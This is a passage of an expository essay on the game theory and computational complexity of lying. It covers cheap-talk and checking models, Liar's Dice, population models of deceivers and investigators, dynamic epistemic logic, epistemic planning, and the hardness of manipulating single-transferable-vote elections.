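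Suppose a contractor knows what a repair will cost, while his client thinks any figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. She wants to budget exactly the true cost, and he wants her to budget 10 more. If she took his figures at face value, he would add 10. She would learn to subtract 10, he would then add 20, and so on, so no exact figure he gives is credible.

He can, however, credibly say "under 30" or "over 30". The client then budgets the middle of the range, 15 or 65. If the true cost is 30, he would like her to budget 40, which is equally far from both. When the true cost is lower than 30 he prefers a budget of 15, and when it is higher he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie about the range. If he wanted her to budget 25 or more above the true cost, even these statements would not be credible.

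A rational listener therefore ignores a speaker who wants the same response whatever the truth is, who loses nothing by lying and whose claims nobody checks. A salesman who wants the highest possible price for every car is in this position. His words carry no information, which is why economists call the outcome babbling, and he deceives nobody.

Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani showed in *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* (2007) that credulous listeners make lying worthwhile again. Their model gives the speaker a cost of lying, which Sadakane and Tam note can also be interpreted as some listeners taking statements at face value.

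Suppose that half of the contractor's clients are credulous in this sense, and that he cannot tell which. The others know his strategy and correct for it. Suppose that his dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the client's budget and the one he wants, and that he can quote any figure. He then adds 20 to every true cost, so he quotes 70 for a repair that costs 50. Credulous clients budget 70, and the others subtract 20 and budget 50. He wants both groups to budget 60.

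He adds 10 divided by the share of credulous clients, so if only a quarter are credulous, he adds 40. He exaggerates more when credulous clients are rarer because they are his reason for restraint. He does not want them to budget 90 for a job that costs 50.

If he were always honest and everyone believed him, each client would budget 10 less than he wants. These lies leave him better off than that only if more than half of his clients are credulous. With fewer, the exaggeration hurts him, but he cannot stop on his own. For example, if a quarter are credulous and he honestly quotes 50, the other clients will subtract the usual 40 and budget 10.

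Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* replaces the credulous listeners with a direct cost to the speaker that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. This cost may be moral or mental, and it can make a speaker's words informative even when every listener is suspicious. When the cost is zero, the model reduces to Crawford and Sobel's.

### Checks as a deterrent

Sadakane and Tam allow the listener in a cheap-talk model to pay for a check. Their speaker, like the car salesman, always wants to appear as good as possible, so without checks the only outcome would be babbling. The check reveals whether the claim is true but not what the truth is.

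If every level of quality is equally likely, then in the equilibrium that is best for buyers, sellers of the best cars state the quality precisely and truthfully. Sellers of the worst cars make the same claims, so buyers check some of these claims at random. Sellers of middling cars say something vague and true, such as "reasonable condition", which buyers never check.

Buyers gain from this arrangement because the checks deter exaggeration. A seller with a middling car who exaggerates its quality risks being caught, and buyers would then assume his car is one of the worst. The information from the checks gives buyers no net gain, since Sadakane and Tam prove that its value exactly equals the cost of obtaining it. The office is in the same position, since its calls save it on average as much as they cost.

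For the same reason, a check that reveals less can be more useful. If a check revealed the car's true quality, the seller of a middling car who was caught lying would still get a middling price, so he would have nothing to lose by lying. Sadakane and Tam show that honest communication breaks down under such a check.

Buyers also don't check if their initial expectations of the cars are too high. A lie can then raise those expectations only if there are few liars among many honest sellers, which makes a check not worth its cost. The same reasoning gave the clerk's 5% threshold, but in this model the share of lies depends on what buyers already believe.

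### Liar's Dice

Liar's Dice, the coin game that van Ditmarsch and colleagues analyse, is at the opposite extreme from the trusting office. Both players stake one euro. The first player adds another euro if she announces heads instead of conceding, and the second adds another if he challenges her instead of giving up.

If he gives up, he loses 1 euro. If he challenges and she is truthful, he loses 2, which is 1 euro worse than giving up. If he challenges and she is lying, he wins 2, which is 3 euros better. Under the checking rule, he should therefore challenge once more than one announcement in four is a lie. Her best strategy is to lie on a third of tails, which keeps the share of lies at exactly one in four. He challenges two thirds of the time, so a third of her lies succeed, compared with three quarters of the supplier's.

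On average she wins a third of a euro per round. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues write that she would win only a sixth if she were always honest against this opponent, but their own payoff table gives a third. She benefits from lying because it changes how he plays. If she never lied, he would give up whenever she announced heads, and her average winnings would fall to zero. Because she sometimes lies, he has a reason to challenge her, and he then pays more when she really has heads.

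Van Ditmarsch and colleagues argue that the listener takes no announcement at face value because the game follows a different protocol from public discourse. In public discourse, people assume that speakers follow the rule "only speak the truth", while in the game the rule is to say whatever improves one's payoff. Even so, the listener does not distrust the speaker completely, since he does well to give up a third of the time.

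The game also depends on her private information. If she could not look at the coin, her best strategy would be to always announce heads, he would always challenge, and the outcome would depend only on chance.

### How deception persists in populations

The office gets the whole benefit of its own checks. In a larger group, everyone benefits when someone exposes a liar, so each member would rather leave the checking to others. *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) studies this problem with people who do not contribute to a common fund instead of liars. When punishing them uses up a lot of the punisher's resources, only non-contributors survive. When it uses few, punishers take over, and if punishers earn a bounty, non-contributors become very rare.

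*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) models deception among 900 agents, who are deceivers, truth-tellers who never check, or investigators, who are honest and bear a cost to check. Agents tend to copy others who do better. In the main simulations, a deceiver gains 0.1 from meeting a truth-teller, and an investigator gains 0.15 from meeting a deceiver. A truth-teller comes out 0.25 ahead of an investigator because it avoids the cost of checking.

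Song and colleagues find that no strategy stays dominant. Deceivers spread among truth-tellers, and investigators spread among deceivers. Once deceivers are rare, truth-tellers displace the investigators, who are spending resources on unnecessary checks, and then deceivers spread again. These cycles occur whether agents meet everyone or only their neighbours in a network.

With these payoffs, all three strategies do equally well when 50% of agents are deceivers, 30% are truth-tellers and 20% are investigators. The share of deceivers is the checking cost (0.25) divided by the benefit, before costs, of deceiving a truth-teller (0.5). Similarly, the share of lies in the checking game is the checking cost divided by the loss from a lie. As before, raising the cost of deception doesn't change the share of deceivers, but truth-tellers replace some of the investigators.

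Song and colleagues also report that penalties for exposed deceivers do not end the cycles. This is weak evidence about real penalties, because in the formula they give, the penalty term reduces the deceiver's loss to an investigator whenever deceiving costs more than checking, as it does in these simulations. Raising the term from 0 to 0.8 shrinks the loss from 0.15 to 0.03.

Their main experiment adds agents that never change strategy, to represent AI systems deployed against deception. Permanent truth-tellers increased deception because they gave deceivers a steady supply of victims. On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, making 13% of agents permanent truth-tellers raised the share of deceivers among the rest to about 85%. Permanent investigators reduced deception, and when they made up 29% of the grid, about 66% of the other agents were truth-tellers.

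Adding more committed agents did not always strengthen these effects. In networks where a few agents have very many contacts, making 1% of agents committed investigators brought truth-telling among the others to about 74%, while somewhat larger shares led to less truth-telling. In the model, investigators are assumed never to make mistakes, and payoffs are assumed to measure advantage over others. The second assumption matters because Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception was stable only when agents cared about outdoing each other.

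*Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) finds similar surprises in a model where defectors can give up some of their payoff to pass as cooperators. Deceivers sometimes do better when they have to give up more, and better detection does not always help cooperators. When each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, weakening deceivers can help a strategy other than cooperation.

People can also avoid liars, which doesn't require police. *Effects of Deception in Social Networks* (Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues, 2014) simulates agents who exchange opinions and whose ties can weaken and break. When all agents tell antisocial lies, which overstate how much the speaker disagrees with the listener, nearly everyone ends up isolated, whereas prosocial lies hold small groups together. But a swindler would usually pretend to agree, which in this model helps preserve the tie.

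## How hard it is to compute the effects of a lie

The office has to make a telephone call to expose a false invoice, but Bill can expose Anne's lie in the number riddle just by thinking. Van Ditmarsch measures the effort of detecting a lie by computational complexity, which covers only the thinking. This effort can explain why people believe lies only if reasoning about a lie is hard, and harder than believing it. Most of the known theorems concern how hard the reasoning is. Whether believing is easier depends on how the listener stores her beliefs.

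### Lies told in the open

Suppose a speaker outside the model announces a falsehood φ to everyone in it. To update the model, a program finds the worlds where φ is true and deletes all links to the other worlds. With 1,000 worlds and two listeners there are at most 2 million links, so a computer can do the update in a fraction of a second if φ is about a plain fact. The update never adds a world, so the next lie takes no longer to process.

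If φ is about beliefs, the program starts with the innermost one. To find where "Carol believes that Bob believes *p*" is true, it marks the worlds where *p* is true, then the worlds from which all of Bob's links lead to marked worlds, and then does the same with Carol's links. Each further layer of belief takes one more pass over the links. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) reports that model checking for the logic of truthful public announcements is in P, even if formulas can mention common belief. The result also holds for lies, because the update deletes the same links whether or not φ is true in the actual world. A program can therefore quickly test whether a lie meets van Ditmarsch's tentative precondition for success, which includes a common belief.

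Van Ditmarsch's action model for one agent lying to another has three events: a truthful statement, a lie and a bluff. Combining a model with an action model can create new worlds, because a world splits in two if two events can happen there. Here exactly one of the three events is possible in each world, so the number of worlds stays the same. The revising agent's action model has the same three events with a ranking added.

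Public statements to several skeptical agents look more complicated, because some may accept what others reject. For one listener, van Ditmarsch needs three events: she already believes the opposite, or she considers the statement possible and it is true, or she considers it possible and it is false. For two listeners he needs seven. With *m* listeners, each either believes the opposite or does not, and the statement is either true or false, which gives 2^(m+1) combinations. If everyone rejects the statement, it makes no difference to anyone's beliefs whether it was true, so two combinations merge:

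```
number of events = 2^(m+1) − 1

1 listener: 3      2 listeners: 7      5 listeners: 63      10 listeners: 2,047
```

The model has to distinguish so many cases because a listener who rejects a statement may still learn from it. In an example from van Ditmarsch, a listener believes not-*p* but thinks that someone else may be unsure. When both hear *p*, she still believes not-*p* but now thinks the other person may believe *p*.

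The count of 2,047 greatly overstates the work. These conditions also exclude one another, so no world splits, and a program does not have to list the events. In each world, it can run 11 tests to check whether φ is true and which of the ten listeners believe not-φ, then use the results to decide which links to keep. Model checking is in P if no update adds worlds and each update takes a polynomial number of steps. It is therefore easy to compute what everyone in a given model believes after a lie told in the open.

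### How models grow

The update takes little computation relative to the size of the model, but the model can be enormous. Modeling a listener who is unsure about *n* independent facts takes 2^n worlds. Ten facts require 1,024 worlds and thirty require more than a billion, although the thirty facts would fit on one sheet of paper. If somebody lies to her about one of them, the update removes about half the worlds she considers possible, but a program that stores the worlds individually has to visit them all.

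A model of people's beliefs can grow with each private message. Aucher and Schwarzentruber use the battle of Waterloo as an example. The Duke of Wellington sends Marshal Blücher a message that he wants to attack at dawn. Blücher receives it, but Wellington does not know that he has. Before the message, the model has two worlds, one in which Wellington wants to attack and one in which he does not. Then either the message arrives, which can happen only if he wants to attack, or nothing happens. Both events are possible in the world where he wants to attack, so that world splits in two and the model now has three worlds. If Blücher replies and the reply arrives, Wellington knows that Blücher knows, but Blücher does not know that Wellington knows this. Each further acknowledgement adds another layer of belief and can add more worlds.

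The model assumes that Wellington is honest, so in this example the message can arrive only if he wants to attack. If he might be lying, it could arrive whether or not he wants to attack, and there would be four worlds instead of three.

Now suppose that Dave knows that others may have exchanged up to 20 private messages, but not which ones they sent. If the messages may be lies, any of them could have been sent in any world, so each can double the model. Starting from four worlds:

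```
4 × 2^20 = 4,194,304 worlds
```

Honesty would not help Dave much. Suppose all 20 messages say *p*, *p* is true in two of the four worlds, and people send the message only where it is true. Each message still doubles the number of worlds where *p* is true, and the other two worlds do not multiply, so Dave ends up with 2,097,154 worlds. The model grows mainly because Dave cannot observe the messages, and much less because they may be false.

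These totals are upper limits, because a program can merge two worlds that agree on all the facts and on what everyone believes at every level. For example, if the recipients ignored all 20 messages, only four different worlds would remain. But messages that change what people believe about one another can leave worlds that differ, and merging those would lose information.

### Why private messages make model checking hard

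A program can answer questions about Dave's beliefs without storing four million worlds. Aucher and Schwarzentruber give an algorithm that goes through the combinations of a starting world and a list of events one at a time. It checks whether each combination is possible, tests the formula there and then discards it. This takes little memory but a lot of time. To test one of Dave's beliefs, the program may have to examine all 4,194,304 combinations. If the belief is about what Carol believes, it may have to repeat the whole search for each combination, for a total of about 17.6 trillion checks.

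The algorithm shows that model checking with action models is in PSPACE. Aucher and Schwarzentruber also prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. They call this surprising, because model checking for beliefs alone is in P. Their proof relies on formulas that express "whichever of these events happens", so it left open whether the problem is as hard without such formulas.

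In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) study an observer who is given a starting model and a list of actions, and has to decide whether some statement about beliefs is true afterwards. They show that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even when all agents have consistent beliefs and full insight into them, and even when no agent ever has a false belief.

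Their proof starts from a problem that was already known to be PSPACE-complete, which we can picture as a game. Two players take turns setting switches *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on to true or false. One wants a certain formula about the switches to come out true, and the other wants it to come out false. The problem is to decide whether the first player can always win. Van de Pol and colleagues turn it into a question about beliefs as follows:

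1. Give every switch its own agent, and start with a group of worlds in which markers show that all the switches are on.
2. For each switch, perform an action with two possible events that its agent cannot tell apart. One event leaves everything as it is, and the other removes the marker for that switch. After *m* actions there are 2^m groups of worlds, one for every way of setting the switches.
3. Agent 1's links between groups change only the setting of *x*₁, and likewise for the others. "Agent 1 believes ψ" therefore means that ψ is true for both settings of *x*₁, and "agent 1 considers ψ possible" means that it is true for at least one.

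In a game with two switches, the first player sets *x*₁ and her opponent then sets *x*₂. The question of whether she can make "*x*₁ or *x*₂" true however her opponent sets *x*₂ translates into whether agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 believes "*x*₁ or *x*₂". The answer is yes, because she can turn *x*₁ on. If her opponent sets both switches, the question is whether agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes "*x*₁ or *x*₂", and the answer is no, because both switches may be off. With 50 switches, the list of actions is still short, but it produces more than a thousand trillion groups of worlds. A fast method for answering such questions about beliefs would also quickly decide every game of this kind, and therefore every other problem in PSPACE.

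The actions in the proof are arbitrary events that some agents cannot tell apart, not lies. The proof does not apply to lies told in the open, for which model checking is easy. It is more relevant to people who deceive each other privately, because private messages multiply the worlds in the model in a similar way. But it does not prove that private lies, as opposed to other hidden events, ever produce the hard cases.

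### Could this story be true?

Model checking starts from a given model, but an investigator usually has only a description, such as that Alice lied to Carol, Carol then believed the lie, and Bob believed that Carol believed something else. Deciding whether such a description could be true is a satisfiability problem.

Van Ditmarsch conjectures that this problem is in PSPACE for an outside speaker's announcements, building on Carsten Lutz's 2006 result that satisfiability for truthful public announcements is PSPACE-complete. The obvious method, using the axioms to remove all announcements from the formula and then solving what remains, can make the formula exponentially longer because the axioms copy the announcement as they move it inwards. In the axiom for truthful announcements, φ appears once on the left and twice on the right, and if φ itself contains an announcement, the copies multiply.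 Aucher and Schwarzentruber note that some statements are exponentially shorter with announcements than without them. A proof of membership in PSPACE has to avoid this exponential growth.

The conjecture has not been proved, but there is good reason to expect it to be true, because lies differ so little from truthful announcements here. Both change the model in the same way, and the axiom for lies immediately replaces the lie with a truthful announcement inside the listener's beliefs. A program that searches for a model of the story would have to treat the lie differently only in the world where the speaker tells it, because φ has to be false there.

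Even if the conjecture is true, it gives little support to the explanation based on cost. The logic of lying includes formulas that are only about beliefs, and Aucher and Schwarzentruber point out that satisfiability for those is already PSPACE-complete. Satisfiability with lies is therefore at least that hard, and if van Ditmarsch is right, adding lies doesn't change the complexity class. The problem is hard because it requires working out what people believe about each other, which a listener also has to do in honest conversation.

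Satisfiability becomes harder when the language includes action models. Aucher and Schwarzentruber prove that it is then NEXPTIME-complete. A problem is in NEXPTIME if a computer can check a proposed solution, which may itself be exponentially long, in exponential time. Theorists have proved that NEXPTIME-complete problems have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved this for PSPACE-complete problems.

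The proof translates a tiling puzzle into a formula about beliefs. The puzzle is to cover a square grid with tiles that have coloured edges, so that touching edges have the same colour. A 20-digit binary number can specify a grid with a million rows, so the puzzle's description can be short even if any solution is enormous. The translation again needs formulas of the form "whichever of these events happens", and without them it would become exponentially long. Aucher and Schwarzentruber leave open whether the problem is as hard without such formulas.

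No program can answer every question about what speakers might achieve by talking. Some logical languages can express "after any truthful announcement", so a formula can ask whether anything a speaker could say would convince the clerk. *Satisfiability of Quantified Boolean Announcements* (2022) cites a proof that satisfiability is undecidable for such a language, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every formula. The paper itself shows that the problem becomes decidable if "any announcement" covers only statements about facts, not statements about beliefs. Satisfiability is also undecidable for a language that can express "after some number of repetitions", even if all announcements are truthful and public.

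### Beliefs stored as sentences

Instead of storing its beliefs as possible worlds, a program that keeps track of 30 facts might store a list of 100 rules about them, such as "if the screen is right, Mark has 300 dollars". This list is far shorter than a list of a billion worlds, but the program has to work out what follows from the rules.

A skeptical agent who stores her beliefs as sentences must test whether a new statement is consistent with them. She has to find a combination of true and false facts that satisfies all her beliefs and the new statement, or show that none exists. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is among the hardest problems in NP.

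A revising agent must also decide which beliefs to give up. Suppose the clerk believes that her screen shows Mark's account and that the bank's computer is never wrong. If she accepts that he has 800 dollars, she must give up at least one of these beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which. With ten unrelated conflicts like this, she has 1,024 ways to restore consistency by giving up one belief in each. Under many definitions of revision, she believes *q* afterwards only if *q* follows from every minimal change she could make, and checking whether a change is minimal can take another search. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that for most of the revision methods they studied, deciding what follows from the revised beliefs is harder than any problem in NP, under the usual assumptions, though still within PSPACE. Van Ditmarsch's revising agent avoids this search because her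 model already contains all the worlds and her ranking of them.

The storage method also determines whether believing is cheaper than checking:

| What the listener does | Beliefs stored as worlds | Beliefs stored as sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts without a test | Finds the worlds where the statement is true and deletes links to the rest | Adds a line to the list |
| Tests for a contradiction first | Finds the worlds where the statement is true and sees whether she considers any of them possible | May have to search through exponentially many combinations |
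| Revises her beliefs | Finds the worlds where the statement is true and changes the ranking | Usually a harder search still |

A listener who stores possible worlds saves no work by believing a statement without checking it. To accept the statement, she has to find out in which worlds it is true, and if it is true in none of the worlds she considers possible, she has already found the contradiction. Rejecting it may even take less work, since she then has no links to delete.

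A listener who stores sentences does save effort by accepting what she is told, so van Ditmarsch's explanation fits her better. Her list of sentences may become inconsistent without her noticing. She only postpones some of the work, because she will have to reason about the list when she needs to know what follows from it, for example whether to pay Mark. But many statements never matter again, and for those she avoids the work.

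Human memory is probably neither a list of worlds nor a tidy list of sentences. A listener who stores worlds automatically compares each statement with everything they believe. The experiments in which people fail to use what they know suggest that people do not.

### What keeps the reasoning manageable

A theorem about the worst case leaves open which features of a situation make it hard. Researchers can study this with parameterized complexity, which measures the features separately. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for some feature *k* if a program can solve it within

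```
f(k) × polynomial in the size of the input
```

where *f* may grow as fast as it likes. The input can then be large without causing trouble as long as *k* is small.

Van de Pol and colleagues apply this to their observer by considering seven features: the numbers of agents, basic facts, actions, and possible events per action; the lengths of the events' conditions and of the question; and how deeply the beliefs in the question are nested.

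| Features that stay small | Features that may grow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events per action, actions | All others | Tractable |
| Agents, conditions, events per action, question length, nesting | Facts, actions | Hard |
| Conditions, events per action, question length, nesting, facts | Agents, actions | Hard |
| Agents, events per action, question length, nesting, facts | Conditions, actions | Hard |
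| Agents, conditions, question length, nesting, actions | Events per action, facts | Hard |
| Conditions, nesting, facts, actions | Agents, events per action, question length | Hard |
| Agents, question length, nesting, facts, actions | Conditions, events per action | Hard |

"Hard" here means not fixed-parameter tractable, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Van de Pol and colleagues leave two combinations of parameters unresolved. In every row marked "hard", either the number of actions or the number of events per action may grow.

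In the tractable case, *u* actions with at most *e* events each multiply the size of the model by at most e^u. Five private messages that may or may not arrive multiply it by at most 32, and 20 messages by at most about a million. The effects of a short deception among friends are therefore easy to compute, but those of one that involves dozens of secret messages may not be.

The bound can also be far too high. If one agent makes 20 public statements, and each may be truthful, a lie or a bluff, the formula allows the model to grow by a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. The model actually gains no worlds, because the three conditions are mutually exclusive.

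Computing the effects of a lie is still hard with few agents and only one or two layers of belief if there are many facts and actions. Van de Pol and colleagues note that cognitive scientists often blame the order of theory of mind for making this kind of reasoning intractable, and that their own results do not explain why people find higher orders difficult. The recent logic by Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, which limits the order at which each agent can reason, may describe people well. But in the model of van de Pol and colleagues, such a limit would not by itself make the computation manageable.

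The tasks that psychologists use involve only a few actions and events, so the models are small. In the classic false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Software also performs better than one might expect from the theorems. According to Aucher and Schwarzentruber, DEMO, a program that computes the effects of action models, was no slower than other model checkers on the same problems, and often faster. All the programs could still fail on larger problems, so the comparison shows only that the approach is competitive.

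### From hard reasoning to belief by default

Even if it is often hard in practice to work out whether a statement is a lie, that does not mean people will believe it.

Van de Pol and colleagues draw a different conclusion from hardness. They start from the thesis that people can only do what they can compute in a realistic amount of time. They conclude that a model of reasoning that requires more time does not describe how people reason, unless something restricts the situations it has to handle. On this view, a proof that detecting lies is PSPACE-hard in some logic would be evidence that the logic does not describe how listeners reason. It would not show that listeners consider the computation, find it too demanding and decide to trust the speaker. Listeners may use quicker methods that the logic leaves out, such as asking whether the speaker has something to gain.

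Complexity theorems also measure how much computation someone outside the model needs to determine what an agent believes. The agents themselves do no computation, so they would believe the same things however hard the logic of lying turned out to be. The logic therefore cannot explain their beliefs by how much effort checking takes.

A real listener who gives up on checking a statement can believe it, reject it, or have no opinion. Complexity theory gives no reason to prefer any of these. Human players can't find the perfect move in chess either, but they don't therefore trust whatever their opponents recommend. As with the invoices, the effort of checking a statement is a reason to believe it only where lies are rare.

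### Agents with limited reasoning

Logicians have tried to model effort by dropping the assumption that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published a logic in which every agent has a set of formulas it is aware of. An agent believes φ explicitly only if φ is true in all the worlds it considers possible and belongs to this set. Under one interpretation they suggest, the set contains the formulas whose truth the agent can work out within a certain time. Bill could then believe only implicitly that Anne cannot know his number, because he has not had time to work that out. The set contains the conclusions he can reach, but does not show how he reaches them or how much effort each one takes.

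Other logics treat every inference as a separate event that uses up some of the agent's resources. Sonja Smets and Anthia Solaki presented one in 2018, in which rules of inference have cognitive costs and an agent can apply a rule only if it can still afford to. To see how this could work with lies, suppose that Anne says "I know your number" and that Bill, who has 3, needs four steps to refute her:

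1. Anne has 2 or 4.
2. If she has 2, she considers it possible that I have 1 or 3.
3. If she has 4, she considers it possible that I have 3 or 5.
4. Either way, she does not know my number.

If Bill can take only three steps, he never finds the contradiction. Whether he then believes Anne depends on a further rule. He believes the lie if he accepts every statement he has not refuted. If he instead accepts only statements he has shown to be consistent with his beliefs, he rejects the lie, along with many true statements. A logic with such a limit on reasoning can therefore describe a listener who believes a lie because refuting it is too much work, which van Ditmarsch's logic cannot do. But it has to assume that the listener accepts whatever he has not refuted, because the limit is compatible with either rule.

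The checking rule for the office can supply the missing reason. Suppose that Bill loses 1 point for each step he works through and 20 points if he believes a lie. He should work through the four steps only if he thinks the chance of a lie is above 20%. Below that, he does better to believe Anne without working through them, as long as believing her is better than ignoring her.

This calculation assumes that Bill knows in advance that four steps will be enough. Usually a listener cannot tell whether a refutation is a few steps away or does not exist, and estimating its length also takes reasoning. She may have to set a limit based on experience and stop when she reaches it.

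The effort can also depend on how long a conversation has lasted. Suppose that Anne has 10 and Bill has 11, and that they take turns saying truthfully that they do not know each other's number. Each statement rules out one more pair at the left end of the chain. Anne can first truthfully say "I know your number" in the eleventh statement. If she says it in the seventh, it could be true only if she had 6. Bill knows that she has 10 or 12, so he can tell that she is lying. But if he has lost track of whether this is the seventh statement or the eleventh, he cannot tell the lie from the truth. A computer can keep track by deleting one pair after each statement, so the example is easy by the standards of complexity theory, even if it is hard for Bill.

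## What lying costs the liar

Belief by default makes sense where lies are rare, and van Ditmarsch also suggests why they might be. He writes that the computational effort of lying "seems a strong incentive against it". If he is right, complexity supports belief by default in two ways, because believing saves listeners effort and the effort of lying makes lies rare enough that listeners are seldom deceived. This argument holds only if lying is harder than telling the truth, and hard enough to deter people.

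### The liar's tasks

An honest speaker can say whatever she believes. A liar has four further tasks:

1. Find a false claim that the listener will accept.
2. Foresee how the listener will reply.
3. Remember what he has said, and to whom.
4. Keep his later statements consistent with the lie.

The first task is computationally easy if the liar knows what the listener believes, because a program can quickly compute the effect of a lie told in the open. Often he does not know, as Anne did not in the number riddle, and he cannot find out by computing.

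The fourth task is the clearest disadvantage of lying. True statements are consistent with one another because the actual world makes all of them true, so an honest speaker whose beliefs are correct never has to check that her story is consistent. A liar has to imagine a situation that fits his lie, everything he has already said and everything the listener knows. If he works from a list of sentences, he faces the same kind of search as a skeptical agent who stores her beliefs that way.

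He can avoid most of this search by basing the lie on something that really happened. A man who went to the cinema on Monday can claim that he went on Tuesday. He then answers questions about the film, the queue and his seat from memory, and only has to watch for details that differed between the two days, such as the weather. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report that many liars who misrepresent themselves describe real experiences and change a few crucial details, which makes them more fluent and harder to catch.

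Lies are hardest to remember when the liar tells different people different things. If he gives ten friends ten versions of an evening, any of the 45 pairs of friends may compare what he told them. If he tells them all the same version, he has only one to remember, but all ten have to find it believable.

Children learn these tasks one at a time. In a common experiment, an adult asks a child to guess a toy from its sound, leaves the room and later asks whether the child peeked. Most children can lie about this from the age of four, but what they say next often reveals the lie. To maintain it, they must also pretend not to know what the toy is, which children manage from about seven or eight. Psychologists link telling a lie to first-order theory of mind, and maintaining it to second-order theory of mind, which still takes adults effort.

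### Planning a series of statements

Sometimes no single statement will produce the belief that the liar wants. Suppose that Mark has 300 dollars and knows it, because he checked his balance yesterday. He wants the bank clerk to believe that he has 800. She does not know whether he checked, and she thinks that he could be wrong if he did not. She considers four situations possible:

| Did he check? | Does he have 800? | Does he believe that he has 800? | Fits "I checked yesterday" | Fits "I have 800 dollars" |
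|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (actual) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Each statement alone leaves open a situation in which he does not have the money. After both, only the second row remains, and she believes him. The first statement is truthful, so a plan to deceive can include truthful statements.

Logicians call this epistemic planning. A planning task consists of a starting model, a list of available actions and a goal, which is a formula about facts or beliefs. A plan is a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. The plan existence problem is to decide whether a task has a plan.

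If Mark speaks in the open to one credulous listener, a program can always solve the problem. Each statement that changes her beliefs deletes at least one of her links, and a model with *N* worlds has at most N² of them. With four worlds, no plan needs more than 16 statements. Given a fixed list of things he might say, a program can also check a proposed plan quickly, so the problem is in NP.

In 2011, Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved that the general problem of deciding whether a plan exists is undecidable. Their proof turns the steps of an arbitrary computer program into actions that change beliefs. The model of the agents' beliefs serves as the program's memory, and it can grow without limit because actions can add possible worlds. A plan exists if and only if the program eventually stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program. *A Gentle Introduction to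 Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) states that two agents are enough for undecidability, even if no action changes the facts.

Several restrictions make the problem decidable again. Bolander lists three of the results below, and *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) adds the case of a single agent:

| Restriction | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| Only one agent | Decidable |
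| Whether an action can happen depends only on facts, not on beliefs | Decidable |
| The same, and actions do not change facts | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, and all actions are of certain simple types, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |

In the second row, each layer of belief in the goal adds another exponential to the known upper bound on the running time. The bound is therefore much higher for planning to make Carol believe that Bob believes *p* than for planning to make her believe *p*.

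A lie does not obviously meet these restrictions, because its condition is that the speaker believes not-*p*. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) notes that planning is already undecidable when conditions can mention one layer of belief and actions can also change facts. Lies on their own change only beliefs, so that result does not settle how hard they are to plan. If everyone takes for granted that the speaker knows whether *p* is true, we can replace "she believes not-*p*" with "*p* is false", and the lie then meets the restrictions.

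In *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) make planning decidable by restricting the agents' reasoning instead of the actions. They add an axiom of commutativity, which requires that if one agent knows that a second knows something, the second also knows that the first knows it. But private messages such as Wellington's to Blücher break the axiom, because the sender does not know that the message has arrived. The result also concerns knowledge, which cannot be false, so it does not directly cover agents who believe lies.

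Undecidability does not prevent a liar from eventually finding a plan if one exists. He can try every plan with one step, then every plan with two, and so on until one works. But no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists, so he may keep searching for one that doesn't. With ten possible statements, he has 111,110 plans of up to five steps to try, which is a lot for a person but very few for a computer.

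Fixed plans also leave out the second task, since the listener may answer. Bill's lie in the number riddle, for example, worked only because of Anne's reply. A careful liar needs a strategy with an action for each possible reply. Bolander wrote in 2017 that researchers had studied the complexity of finding fixed sequences only. The paper on reachability games extends the problem to players who act against each other, and finds that it becomes easier when all actions are public announcements.

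### False ballots

Van Ditmarsch uses elections to illustrate the incentive against lying. He writes that in well-designed voting procedures, computing how to vote insincerely is intractable, so a sincere vote is the best strategy. The paper he cites is instead about how hard it is for a chair to control an election through the order of the agenda, but there is a well-known result about insincere voting under the single transferable vote.

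Under this rule, voters rank the candidates. To fill one seat, officials count first choices, eliminate the candidate with the fewest, and pass those ballots to the next candidate on each. They repeat this until one candidate is left. Suppose that 19 people vote:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | Left, Centre, Right |
| 3 | Centre, Left, Right |
| 2 | Centre, Right, Left |
| 6 | Right, Centre, Left |

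Centre has only five first choices and is eliminated. Three of those ballots pass to Left, who beats Right by 11 to 8. If one supporter of Right falsely ranks Centre first, Right has five first choices to Centre's six and is eliminated instead. Right's ballots then pass to Centre, who beats Left by 11 to 8, so the voter gets his second choice instead of his last.

A voter who considers lying about his preferences under the single transferable vote has only six full rankings to try when there are three candidates, but more than two billion billion when there are 20. He cannot easily predict a ranking's effect by considering each position separately, because each elimination depends on the earlier ones and his ballot may count for a different candidate in each round. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a ballot that makes a chosen candidate win is NP-hard, even for a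 voter who knows how everyone else will vote.

The proof shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm argued in 2006 that no reasonable voting rule is hard to manipulate in most elections. In 2010, Toby Walsh tested the single transferable vote on random ballots and on ballots from real elections. In almost every case, his program easily found a ballot that would let a single voter change the result, or proved that none existed. Voters therefore have little reason to be honest just because manipulation is hard in the worst case. Not knowing how others will vote is probably a greater obstacle, but that is a lack of information rather than a computational difficulty.

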